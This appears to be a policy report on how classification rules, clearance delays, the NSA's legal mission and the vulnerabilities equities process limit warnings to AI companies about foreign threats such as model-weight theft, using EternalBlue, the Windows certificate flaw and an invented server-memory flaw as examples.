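The ESF relied on the legal authority of another body, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. The Federal Advisory Committee Act can require federal officials to hold open meetings when they seek advice from a group of outsiders, but a secret flaw in millions of computers can't be safely discussed in public. The Department of Homeland Security had set up the council so that officials and companies could talk privately. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the council's exemptions from the act let companies discuss cyber risks candidly.

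The council also eased companies' worries about legal and regulatory scrutiny, according to Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025). Its members could exchange information and develop joint recommendations, and the ESF's panels needed to do both.

In March 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the council as part of the Trump administration's effort to cut federal advisory committees. DHS's *Notice of Termination of FACs* (2025) made the decision effective March 7. Noem had identified the council as one of eight committees that had fulfilled their purpose, according to Friedman's *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (2025).

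Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership* reported that CISA said the industry groups that had worked through the council would continue. But many meetings between agencies and companies effectively stopped, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Within days of the termination, CISA officials told industry representatives that they planned to get the same authorities under another name, according to a source quoted in Friedman's (2025) *CISA considers options to rework critical infrastructure partnership structure with feedback from industry*.

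More than a year later, on June 30, 2026, CISA introduced the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It allows companies and agencies to form four types of council, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026). The official description, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, includes intelligence and national security officials among the participants, so ANCHOR-CI might be able to host the ESF.

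It is unclear whether the ESF still meets. In April 2025, a month after the council ended, NSA's *Enduring Security Framework* still described the ESF as working under the council. In August 2026, the newest ESF release listed in NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* was from July 2024. The lack of newer releases suggests that the ESF may be inactive, but panels could be meeting privately, as they did for its first 12 years.

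The NSA has other ways to work on AI. In October 2026 its Super Intelligence Security Center and NIST issued guidance on how organizations should prepare for AI-related incidents, according to an NSA announcement. In December the agency said it was working with AI companies to defend them against foreign spies "actively targeting" their technology and staff, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026). It could provide this help through the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, without an ESF panel.

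## What classification and clearance rules keep from companies

The NSA may want to warn an AI company about a threat but be unable to tell the engineers who could act on it. If the information is classified, an employee must have a personnel clearance and a need-to-know before hearing it. The company normally also needs a facility clearance, and the conversation has to take place in an approved room or on an approved network.

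### The decision to classify

Presidents set most of the rules on government secrets by executive order. The main one is *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama issued in 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees it. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold.

1. The official has the authority to classify, which comes from the president or through written delegation.
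2. The government owns, produced or controls the information, or someone produced it for the government.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories. These include intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, and the vulnerabilities of systems related to national security.
4. The official expects that disclosure would damage national security and can identify or describe the damage.

Because of the second condition, a company's engineers can fix and announce a flaw they find in their own product, while the same flaw in an NSA report can be Top Secret.

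Officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify something are supposed to leave it unclassified, and if they doubt the level, they should choose the lower one. They may not use classification to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. But the rule about doubt doesn't give anyone a right to challenge a decision in court. People who already hold classified information may contest its status within the government and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies, but a company that has never seen the information can't.

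Classification normally lasts 10 years, but an official can set a period of up to 25. Software changes much faster, so information about a program can stay classified after the program is no longer in use. The order requires officials to declassify information as soon as it stops meeting the conditions for classification, but someone has to notice that it no longer meets them.

Most people who mark a document as classified are applying an earlier decision, not making a new one. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarizes classified information must carry the original marking over to the new document. This is called derivative classification, and it applies to short emails as well as long reports.

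### Clearing a person

Under Executive Order 13526, a person must be found eligible by an agency, sign a nondisclosure agreement, and need to know the information before getting access to classified material. Foreign nationals generally can't get a clearance. In rare cases an agency can approve limited access for them, but that access doesn't include the most sensitive intelligence.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the government's background investigations. Officials then weigh the results and decide whether to grant a clearance, a step called adjudication. In 2026, ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported these average times for contractors' employees seeking their first clearance.

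| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

An AI company that started the clearance process today for an uncleared engineer could expect a Top Secret decision in about eight months, with more than half of that time coming after the investigation had finished.

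Other official figures look much better, but they cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, and 40 days for moderate-risk ones, which include Secret. If the 60-day and 97-day figures covered the same people, the slowest tenth would have waited an average of about 430 days for the investigation alone. This is only a rough indication of how long slow cases can take, because one of the two groups includes government staff and the other doesn't. An engineer who has lived abroad or has foreign relatives, as many AI researchers do, could well be among the slowest tenth.

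The number of pending investigations is also rising again, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third quarter of the fiscal year. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a job board's blog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in December 2025 that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate and that a third of the data were off by more than 20 percent.

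The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of workers who go through vetting can start their jobs after a preliminary decision. That helps agencies fill posts, but the estimate doesn't show how soon a new employee could read signals intelligence.

A company could save time by hiring people who already have clearances, because the Defense Department takes about two days to accept someone it has already vetted. But the government now monitors cleared people continuously through automated record checks. Industry representatives told DCSA that one unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new contract or program, and that they have no reliable timetable for resolving these alerts.

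An engineer can also learn what an intelligence agency knows by working there for a few years. But according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*, the clearance process takes 9 to 12 months on average, and an existing clearance may not speed it up.

### Clearing a company

A cleared engineer who joins an uncleared AI company can't receive classified information there. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual*, part 117 of the federal regulations on national defense, bars a company and its employees from access until the government has found the company eligible. This rule is in the manual's section on facility clearances, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*.

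A company can't apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company's access must serve a legitimate need of the US or a foreign government. That requirement is harder to meet for an AI company that wants intelligence to protect a commercial product than for a company bidding to build a radar, because the AI company's need comes from its own business.

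An agency might be able to get around this, because the regulation covers agreements as well as contracts. The agency could perhaps argue that protecting American AI models is a government need and sponsor a company under an agreement to protect them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with AI companies, which may include threat intelligence and help with vetting staff, but it doesn't mention clearances.

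A sponsored company must be organized and located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its facility security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all hold clearances, and the last two must also be US citizens and employees of the company. The company also needs enough other cleared staff to run its security program. A large AI company could hire these people easily, but the cost would be noticeable for a startup with 30 researchers.

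The government also examines who controls the company. Under the federal rule *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is considered to be under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in ways that could put classified information or work at risk. A small foreign shareholding isn't necessarily a problem, but the government is likely to question an AI company that raises billions of dollars from a foreign state's investment fund and gives the fund a board seat in return.

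Companies with foreign owners can often keep or get a clearance by agreeing to limits on the owner's influence. Some companies that do this through a special security agreement also need a separate government finding that giving them the most sensitive categories of information serves the national interest. For communications security material and sensitive compartmented information, the agency that controls the material must also agree, as the Information Security Oversight Office explained when it revised the process. Much of what the NSA knows about foreign hackers probably falls into those categories.

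A company with a facility clearance needs separate government approval to store classified material. Some cleared companies don't have it, so their staff have to read classified documents elsewhere. A clearance also only covers material up to a set level, so a company cleared for Secret can't receive a Top Secret report.

The government can end a company's clearance when the company no longer needs access, and the company must then return or dispose of its classified material. An AI company that qualified through one military contract could lose its access to intelligence when that contract ended, even if foreign hackers were still trying to break in. An agency can also request a limited clearance for a single contract, agreement or circumstance, but it must show a compelling need and formally accept the risk. A limited clearance might suit a one-time warning, but only for the requesting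 agency's own information.

### Need-to-know, rooms and networks

A cleared engineer at a cleared company must still have a need-to-know to read a classified report. The engineer may not know that a relevant report exists, and so can't ask for it.

Under Executive Order 13526, an agency such as the FBI could give an NSA report to a cleared company without asking the NSA first, provided the usual conditions for access were met. But the NSA can mark a report to require its permission. This protects the NSA's sources from another agency's mistakes, but the agency closest to the company may have to wait for an answer.

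The company must protect what it receives as well as the government would. Staff normally read sensitive compartmented information in a specially built room where phones aren't allowed, and send it only over approved networks. Most of an AI company's code, discussions and computers are on other networks, so an engineer can learn something in that room and have no permitted way to mention it back in the office.

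### Ways around the rules

The NSA can often avoid these obstacles by writing something that isn't classified. Whenever practicable, Executive Order 13526 requires officials to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum, or to prepare a version that is unclassified or classified at the lowest possible level. Intelligence reports sometimes have a "tear line," below which the author has written a version for a wider audience. The name comes from paper reports, whose readers could tear off the bottom part and pass it on.

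Suppose a classified report describes hackers in a particular foreign unit who are using a certain server address and complaining about one company's new login system. The tear line might include only the address. The company can block it within minutes and search its records for past connections, but it doesn't learn that the hackers are struggling with its login system. Knowing that could persuade it to extend the system to more staff. The company also can't tell whether the address came from a reliable intercept or an analyst's guess.

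Declassification gives companies more, because every engineer can read the result and discuss it with suppliers. Attackers can read it too, and once it has spread, the government can't effectively make it secret again. Only the official who classified the information, that person's successor, a supervisor or someone with delegated authority can approve declassification. Information stays officially classified even if a newspaper publishes it, so a cleared employee may have to avoid confirming something that colleagues are openly discussing.

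A read-in, a briefing that gives someone access to particular classified information, can be very quick. The chief executives who heard about the BIOS threat in 2010 had one-day clearances. Executive Order 13526 also lets an agency head or designee disclose classified information to people who would normally be ineligible, if necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Officials must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and report the disclosure to the agency that produced the information.

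The information stays classified afterward. An executive can approve money for a security project but can't tell the staff why and, with no document to check, may misremember a technical detail. If the engineers have a question later, the executive may no longer be allowed to hear the answer. These limits mattered less for the BIOS, because the engineers could work from unclassified requirements.

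The Department of Homeland Security can also arrange clearances for some people at companies that run critical infrastructure, even without a classified contract. The industrial security rules make an exception for its program, which has its own process for deciding which companies are eligible. If the department treated an AI company as critical infrastructure, the few people it cleared there could hear about threats and ask questions. They would still need a government room or an approved one of their own for this, and they couldn't pass what they heard to the colleagues who maintain the code.

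### An invented example: a flaw in AI servers

In a hypothetical case, a cloud company rents AI servers to many customers and uses its own software to keep each customer's data in a separate part of the chips' memory. A foreign intelligence service finds a flaw that lets one customer read another's memory by requesting slightly more data than it is entitled to. The service plans to rent a server and copy an AI company's model weights while the chips are using them.

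The NSA reads the foreign service's messages and learns about the plan. Twelve engineers at the cloud company maintain the software. Five are foreign nationals, and only one of the seven Americans has a Top Secret clearance, which she got for a government contract. The code is in an unclassified system, along with the tickets the engineers use to describe problems and plan their work.

1. An NSA analyst writes a report about the flaw. The messages are Top Secret, so the report is too.
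2. Officials decide not to keep the flaw for spying. But they want it to stay classified for now, because only a few people in the foreign service know about it, and a sudden fix might lead them to suspect that someone is reading their messages.
3. The NSA looks for someone at the company to tell. If the company had no facility clearance, or only a Secret one, the knowledge would stop here. This company has a Top Secret facility clearance.
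4. The five foreign nationals can't read the report. Clearing the other six Americans would take about eight months, so the NSA can tell only the engineer who already has a clearance.
5. Her clearance came from other work, so an official has to agree that she needs to know about this flaw.
6. She goes to an approved room, reads the report and leaves without notes.

The engineer knows the software well and sees at once how to repair it. In simplified form, she needs to add one line:

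`if (end_of_request > end_of_customer_memory) refuse();`

The repair makes the software reject any request that runs past the end of the customer's own memory. It takes a minute to write, but it reveals the flaw, because anyone who reads it can tell that the software previously allowed such requests.

Her company doesn't let engineers change this software alone. She must open a ticket explaining the problem, write a test and get a colleague's approval. If she explained the problem honestly, she would be putting a summary of a Top Secret report on an unclassified system. The test would have to make the forbidden request and check that the software refused it, so it would be a working demonstration of the attack. The colleague who reviews the change will ask why she wants it, and may be one of the five foreign nationals.

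She could call the change routine tidying, but that would mislead her colleagues, and an attentive one might still work out the secret. A colleague who doesn't know why the line is there might also remove it six months later to make the software faster. And because nobody had marked the change as urgent, the company might not install it until the next scheduled update.

She also can't easily help the company find out whether the attack has already happened. The staff who investigate break-ins would need to know which requests to look for in their records, and telling them would reveal the flaw. She could instead ask for every unusual memory request from the past year, but they may reasonably treat that as a low priority.

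An uncleared colleague who had found the same flaw by chance could have reported it, fixed it and warned customers that afternoon. The cleared engineer might have found it by chance too, but now that she has seen the report, she can't easily show that an idea about this part of the code didn't come from it. Seeing the report has left her less free to discuss the problem than anyone else on the team.

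The company could build a classified copy of its code, where cleared engineers could discuss the flaw openly and test the repair properly. But the servers that need protecting are outside the classified system, so the company eventually has to install the repaired program on them. Skilled attackers routinely compare old and new versions of a program to find out what a repair changed.

The NSA could instead write a tear line. One reading "Check that the memory software refuses requests past the end of a customer's area" would let all twelve engineers start work, but it would reveal the flaw. A vaguer one, such as "Foreign hackers are interested in software that separates customers", would be safer and could justify a review. But the engineers would then have to search the whole program without knowing whether there was a problem, and could easily miss the flaw.

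It might be better to hide the repair in a larger improvement. The NSA could help the company write a general requirement that the software check every memory request, and the engineers could apply it throughout the program. The foreign service would see dozens of new checks and couldn't be sure that one of them had prompted the rest. The BIOS project worked in a similar way. But this approach would take weeks or months, and the foreign service could rent a server tomorrow.

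If the danger were that close, it would probably be best to declassify the flaw and keep only the source secret. The NSA could give the company's ordinary security team a plain technical description, as it did for Microsoft in 2020. The engineers could then fix the software without anyone having to know about the intercepted messages, though the foreign service might still guess the source.

### What disclosure can cost

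That guess could lead the foreign service to change how it communicates, and the NSA might then lose its warning of the next attack and of attacks on many other companies. The cloud company would naturally want this flaw fixed today, because most of the harm from losing those warnings would fall on others. Officials also have to consider people who may never learn that an intercept protected them.

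Disclosure can also help attackers. A technical description of a flaw is useful to anyone who wants to exploit it, and some organizations take months to install a patch. Describing how to detect intruders also helps intruders hide.

Some US intelligence comes from foreign governments, and Executive Order 13526 presumes that disclosing it without authorization damages national security. An ally might share less if it found its reports in a company's ticket system.

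DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, quotes a former official who warned that careless declassification could mean "blowing up cyber exploits, putting foreign relationships at risk, or getting people killed." Outsiders can rarely see or check these dangers, so it is hard for them to tell whether a secret is necessary.

Keeping the number of recipients small is also reasonable, because a foreign state that wants model weights has a strong motive to recruit someone at an AI company. If the NSA briefed a whole engineering department about that state's hackers, it might also be briefing someone who works for that state.

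### Evidence of over-classification

These reasons can justify a particular secret, but the government also classifies a great deal that doesn't need protection. The bipartisan Moynihan Commission concluded in the 1990s that the executive branch's "culture of secrecy" had become so strong that Congress should set classification rules by law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, by Lauren Harper (2026), argues that Congress has largely ignored this advice.

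Harper also gives the most recent government-wide totals, from 2017. Officials made 58,501 original classification decisions that year, and there were 49 million derivative decisions, more than 800 for each original one. The Information Security Oversight Office hasn't published such totals since, because the agencies' figures were too unreliable.

These numbers don't show how many of the decisions were wrong, because one justified secret can appear in thousands of emails that all need the marking. A mistaken marking can spread just as widely, since people who summarize a report must keep its marking even if they think it is unnecessary. Harper works for a group that campaigns for openness, and the examples in the piece mostly concern public records, with little about warnings to companies.

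In the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, Congress found that over-classification confuses officials about what they may share and hinders sharing with the private sector. Congress also directed inspectors general to evaluate how their agencies classified information. The Congressional Research Service discusses the law in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

The incentives still favor secrecy. Officials may face an investigation if they release something harmful, but they will probably never hear about a break-in that a withheld warning could have prevented. Harper proposes financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify, and rewards for staff who successfully challenge a classification marking. Agencies could also measure how long each warning to a company took to leave the classified system and whether the company could act on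 it.

### How useful companies find what they receive

Few companies have publicly described what they got from classified briefings, and nondisclosure agreements are an obvious reason. The BIOS case is still the best evidence that a briefing can be worth the effort.

There is more evidence of disappointment with the ordinary flow of information, including companies' complaints about sharing under the 2015 law and Morgan Adamski's remark about information sent without context. At the same event, which MeriTalk covered, Adamski said not every defense contractor would use what the NSA shared.

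These complaints are mostly about unclassified information, so they don't prove that the classified versions would be better. Sanitization probably removed some of the missing context. But a company may also ignore a good warning because it has no analyst to read it, and clearing more people wouldn't help that company much.

A law enacted in December 2025 requires the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the agency may publish this guidance at classified or unclassified levels. Engineers at AI companies who lack clearances will be able to use only the unclassified part.

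## Limits set by the NSA's legal mission and its interest in spying

Even an NSA warning that contains no secrets can be hard to act on. The agency has wide powers over government systems that handle classified information, but very few over a private company's network. Before its staff can help, it often needs the company's consent, a military contract or another agency's involvement. Sometimes the NSA would rather a company left a flaw unfixed, so that it can spy on foreign targets who use the same product.

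### What the NSA may do inside the United States

The limits on the NSA's defensive work go back to a dispute in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan gave the agency a role in protecting sensitive but unclassified information as well as secrets. Many in Congress didn't want a military spy agency overseeing civilian computers, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 gave the agency now called NIST the job of setting security standards for ordinary government systems. In 1990, National Security Directive 42 made the NSA's director the National Manager for national security systems only.

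The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which replaced this directive in June, keeps that boundary. The director's emergency orders can cover a system that a contractor runs for an agency, but they go to the head of the agency, not to the contractor. Even on national security systems, NSA staff can't look for weaknesses without telling the owning agency's chief information officer, and they provide technical help only on request.

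An AI company that runs a model for a civilian agency therefore needs to know whether the agency classes the system as a national security system, because the NSA's emergency orders can apply to it if so. A commentator in Security Magazine said that deciding which systems qualify is critical to the memorandum's success.

Executive Order 12333, which Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets general rules for intelligence agencies. It authorizes the NSA to collect signals intelligence for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The NSA may collect, keep or share information about Americans, including most American companies, only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The order also lets the NSA lend equipment, technical knowledge or expert staff to other federal agencies, but a lawyer must approve each loan of staff.

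Foreign hackers can take advantage of these rules by renting servers in the United States. Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, told Congress in 2021 that this created a blind spot for the agency. The NSA may watch a hacking group prepare an attack abroad and then lose sight of the attack when it reaches an American company.

CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, leads the government's work with companies that run critical infrastructure. It can order civilian agencies to fix their ordinary systems, but it generally can't order companies to fix theirs. If CISA finds vulnerable critical infrastructure equipment on the internet and can't tell who owns it, Congress lets it subpoena the internet provider for the owner's identity so that it can warn the owner.

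The NSA's options for helping a private company depend on what it wants to do.

| Action | What the NSA needs |
|---|---|
| Publish general advice | No request or contract |
| Scan a company's equipment through its free service | The company's enrollment, which requires a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information |
| Place staff at a company | The company's agreement, and usually a formal staff exchange or a request for experts from another agency, such as the FBI |
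| Monitor a company's network | The company's consent, or separate legal authority for surveillance |
| Test a company's AI model | The company's agreement |

The NSA doesn't have to ask any company before it writes the AI security guidance that Congress ordered in 2025. A company that doesn't qualify for the NSA's scans can ask CISA about similar help. Congress has also authorized temporary staff exchanges between intelligence agencies and companies, but both sides have to agree to the terms.

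Monitoring is the most sensitive of these actions because a company's network carries its customers' and employees' communications. It is usually simpler for the company to monitor its own network and send the NSA the records that seem relevant. Protective DNS is a limited compromise in which the company agrees to let a filtering service see which domains its computers look up, but not the contents of its files.

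The government's program for testing AI models is also voluntary. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA has a key role in it. Letting the NSA test a model doesn't give the agency permission to inspect the data center where the weights are stored.

### Why the NSA might leave a flaw open

The manufacturer of a popular router sends the same update to customers everywhere, so the NSA can't have a flaw fixed for Americans while keeping it exploitable on foreign networks.

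The agency has tried to get around this with the idea of "nobody but us", or NOBUS. A NOBUS flaw is one that the NSA believes only the United States can exploit, perhaps because the attack takes enormous computing power or very rare skills. If that is right, keeping the flaw secret does Americans little harm. But other countries' skills improve, and someone who steals the finished attack can use it without the skills needed to build it.

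In November 2017, Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, gave the government's case for keeping some software flaws secret. In a statement reprinted by Sauter (2017) in *Document*, he called disclosing every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament." He argued that other countries would keep their own flaws secret, and that American disclosures would probably not close the holes those countries were using. He added that the government needs ways into hackers' computers to identify and stop them. Joyce also rejected withholding every flaw.

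His argument depends on how often two groups find the same flaw. A 2017 RAND study estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of a stockpile of secret flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that an outsider finds a given flaw within five years is about 25 percent. Disclosure would therefore be wasted effort much of the time, but a 25 percent chance is a serious risk if the flaw affects hundreds of millions of computers.

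### How the vulnerabilities equities process works

In the vulnerabilities equities process, "equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The government created the process in 2010, but agencies didn't follow it properly for the first few years, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The NSA reviewed the flaws it knew about internally, without fully involving other agencies. The steps below are based on a new charter that the White House published in 2017.

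1. The agency that finds a flaw describes it to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other participating agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to say whether they agree with the recommendation.
4. If they disagree, they have seven business days to discuss it with the agency that found the flaw and try to reach a consensus.
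5. If they can't, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which votes if its members also fail to agree. An agency that objects to the result can take the dispute to the Executive Office of the President.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw tells the vendor, preferably within seven business days. If the decision is to withhold, the board reconsiders it every year.

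If criminals or foreign states start exploiting a flaw that the board has withheld, its members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) lists ten departments and agencies on the board: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department, as does Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Companies aren't members, as the law firm Wiley noted in *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, so the maker of a vulnerable product has no say and may not know that the board is discussing it.

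The White House's *Fact Sheet* lists four groups of criteria for the board's decision. The defensive criteria include how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much damage they could do with it. The operational criteria cover the flaw's value for spying, military operations and criminal investigations, and whether the government could get the same results another way. The other two groups cover how the decision might affect relations with industry and with other countries.

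Some of the defensive questions can count against disclosure. Attackers can use an update to find the flaw it fixes, so the board has to estimate how many users will install the update and how soon. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even vendors struggle to estimate such risks because they often don't know which other products contain their code.

These criteria have no published weights, but the charter favors disclosure. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* requires a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using a flaw to justify withholding it. The board can also choose a middle option, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or telling certain organizations how to protect themselves without revealing it.

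The process covers only newly discovered flaws unknown to the vendor and the public, according to *Vulnerability Equities Process* by CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University center that coordinates the handling of software flaws. CERT/CC adds that a flaw remains useful for attacks until users install the fix. The NSA can therefore disclose a flaw and still use it for a while against targets that are slow to update.

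Several kinds of flaw are exempt from the normal review:

- flaws that an agency bought under a nondisclosure agreement
- flaws that a foreign government shared under an agreement restricting their use
- flaws that agencies use in certain sensitive operations
- flaws that security researchers have already reported for immediate repair

Agencies must still report excluded flaws to the board's chair and tell members how many there were. The exemption for purchases worries critics most. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said such agreements were reportedly very common in the market for flaws, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*. An agency could buy a flaw in an American product without ever having to let the board consider whether it should be fixed.

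TechTarget also reported a concern that the NSA has a conflict of interest because it runs the secretariat. The secretariat can't outvote anyone, but it prepares the meetings and keeps the records. Congress has written only the reporting requirements into law, so a president can change the rest.

### The 90 percent claim

Joyce said in 2017 that the NSA had historically disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws it discovered. That would be encouraging, but nobody outside the government can check it, and officials haven't always used the figure to cover the same set of flaws. A 2015 NSA version covered only flaws that had gone through the agency's internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Zero Day describes the claim as covering flaws that go through the equities process, which would exclude flaws exempt from that process.

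A minor flaw in an obscure program also counts the same in a percentage as one that could let an attacker into every Windows computer. The NSA could disclose 95 harmless flaws, keep the five most dangerous, and truthfully report a rate of 95 percent. And a flaw the agency exploited for years before telling the vendor counts the same as one it reported in the first week.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* contains the first official count to become public: the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023. Agencies had submitted 29 for the first time, and the other 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. The appendix doesn't give the number withheld.

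If those 29 were 90 percent of the year's new cases, the board withheld only about three new flaws. At that rate, it would have needed more than three years to build up the 10 older flaws that it released in 2023. Perhaps the board released an unusual number of old flaws that year, or perhaps it normally withholds more than the 90 percent figure suggests.

The intelligence agencies also couldn't report how many of the 39 flaws vendors had fixed, because they don't collect that information. This is surprising because the charter expects officials to follow up with vendors, and disclosing a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone acts on the disclosure.

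### EternalBlue and the Windows certificate flaw

EternalBlue was an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers through the system they use to share files and printers. When Windows converted certain incoming data from one format to another, it miscalculated how much memory it needed. An attacker could send data that overflowed this memory and take complete control of the machine, without needing a password or a click from the user.

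The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to former officials. If so, it probably found the underlying flaw around 2011 or 2012, when agencies weren't following the equities process properly. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw only after discovering that someone had stolen the tool, according to International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool the following month.

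In May, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files, demanded payment and spread by itself between computers. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the organizations that run public hospitals, and some had to cancel operations. The US government later blamed North Korea.

The NSA handled the Windows certificate flaw that Microsoft fixed in January 2020 very differently. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2020-0601, was in the way Windows checked certificates that use elliptic-curve cryptography. The owner of such a certificate has a secret number, d. Multiplying a standard starting point on the curve, G, by this number gives the public key, Q:

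`Q = d × G`

Anyone may know Q and G, but working out d from them would take an ordinary computer far too long. Windows recognized trusted certificate authorities by their public keys, but it failed to check that a certificate used the right starting point. An attacker could therefore choose a new secret number, d′, and calculate a false starting point, G′, that gave the same public key:

`Q = d′ × G′`

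Windows would then accept the attacker's certificates as if the trusted authority had issued them. The attacker could use them to make malware look like a legitimate company's software, or to impersonate a secure website.

The flaw could have been very useful to the NSA, but the agency told Microsoft about it and, unusually, let the company credit it publicly. On the day Microsoft released the fix, the NSA published technical advice and CISA ordered civilian agencies to install the update within 10 business days. Researchers published working attacks within days, so the disclosure helped attackers, but by then users could protect themselves.

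The government hasn't published its reasons for either decision, though the criteria suggest some. EternalBlue gave an attacker direct control of a machine, which is extremely valuable for spying. The certificate flaw let an attacker deceive a machine, but the attacker usually still had to intercept its traffic or persuade someone to run a program. It also undermined the signatures the US government itself relied on to tell real software from fake.

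These two cases don't show that the NSA became more open, because outsiders hear about flaws that the agency discloses and tools that somebody leaks, but not about flaws it still keeps. Earlier disclosure would have given WannaCry's victims years to install the fix or replace their computers, and the stolen tool would have worked on far fewer machines. It wouldn't have protected everyone, since many victims hadn't installed a fix that had already been available for two months.

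### The dispute over splitting the agency

After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, President Obama asked five outside advisers to review US surveillance. That December, they recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm, then called the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. They thought that protecting communications conflicted with breaking into them, and that companies would be more willing to work with defenders who didn't belong to a spy agency. They also wanted the government to get nearly all secret software flaws fixed quickly. It could briefly use one for high-priority spying only after senior officials from several agencies reviewed the case.

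Obama didn't split the agency, and in 2016 its director, Michael Rogers, instead merged the spying and defensive directorates into a single Directorate of Operations. Rogers argued that both groups worked on the same technology and networks and would respond faster if they shared people and knowledge. Critics feared that the much larger spying side would absorb the defensive side, and that companies would no longer know which side they were talking to.

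The Cybersecurity Directorate, which Nakasone set up in 2019, partly reversed the merger. It gave the defensive mission its own leader and companies an obvious office to contact, while keeping the defenders close to the intelligence they used. But the same director was still responsible for both missions. The five mission centers planned for 2026 and 2027 don't change that, because the cybersecurity center would also be inside the NSA.

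Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, while France and Germany have separate agencies for cyber defense. GCHQ also runs an equities process, and its former director Robert Hannigan said it disclosed more than 90 percent of the vulnerabilities it found, a rate similar to the NSA's.

The case for moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency is stronger on trust than on getting flaws disclosed. The new agency would still have to argue with the spies over each flaw, but it would do so openly on the review board, perhaps with its own vote, instead of inside the NSA. It might also know of fewer flaws, because it would lose easy contact with the people who are best at finding them. Companies would have one less reason to suspect that their questions were helping someone plan an attack, but some suspicion would remain because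 past concerns about weakened encryption standards also involved the NSA's defensive work.

### Flaws in the equipment that AI companies share

AI data centers in rival countries use much of the same equipment and software. Chinese and American companies have both trained models on Nvidia chips. Many cloud services use the same open-source hypervisors, programs that let several customers share one physical machine while keeping their data separate. Data centers in both countries may also buy network equipment from the same manufacturers.

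Suppose the NSA discovers that an outsider can secretly copy traffic from a switch that connects AI chips. While a large model is running or training, some of its weights may pass through that switch. A foreign intelligence service that found the flaw could steal an American company's model, and the NSA could use the flaw to learn what a Chinese company is building. If the manufacturer fixes the switch, neither the foreign service nor the NSA can use the flaw.

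The defensive criteria would favor disclosure because there are few frontier AI companies, and their skilled staff could install an update quickly. But no criterion specifically covers model theft, and no AI company sits on the board to explain how much damage such theft would do, so the Commerce Department or another member would have to make that argument. The intelligence agencies would also have a strong argument for secrecy, because there may be few other ways into a well-guarded foreign laboratory.

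One of the charter's in-between options might suit this case. The NSA could tell the American AI companies to turn off a remote-management feature without explaining why. That would protect them while leaving foreign switches vulnerable. But an AI company might refuse to disable a useful feature without knowing why, and a curious engineer might find the flaw by examining it. Every other American user of the switch would also remain exposed.

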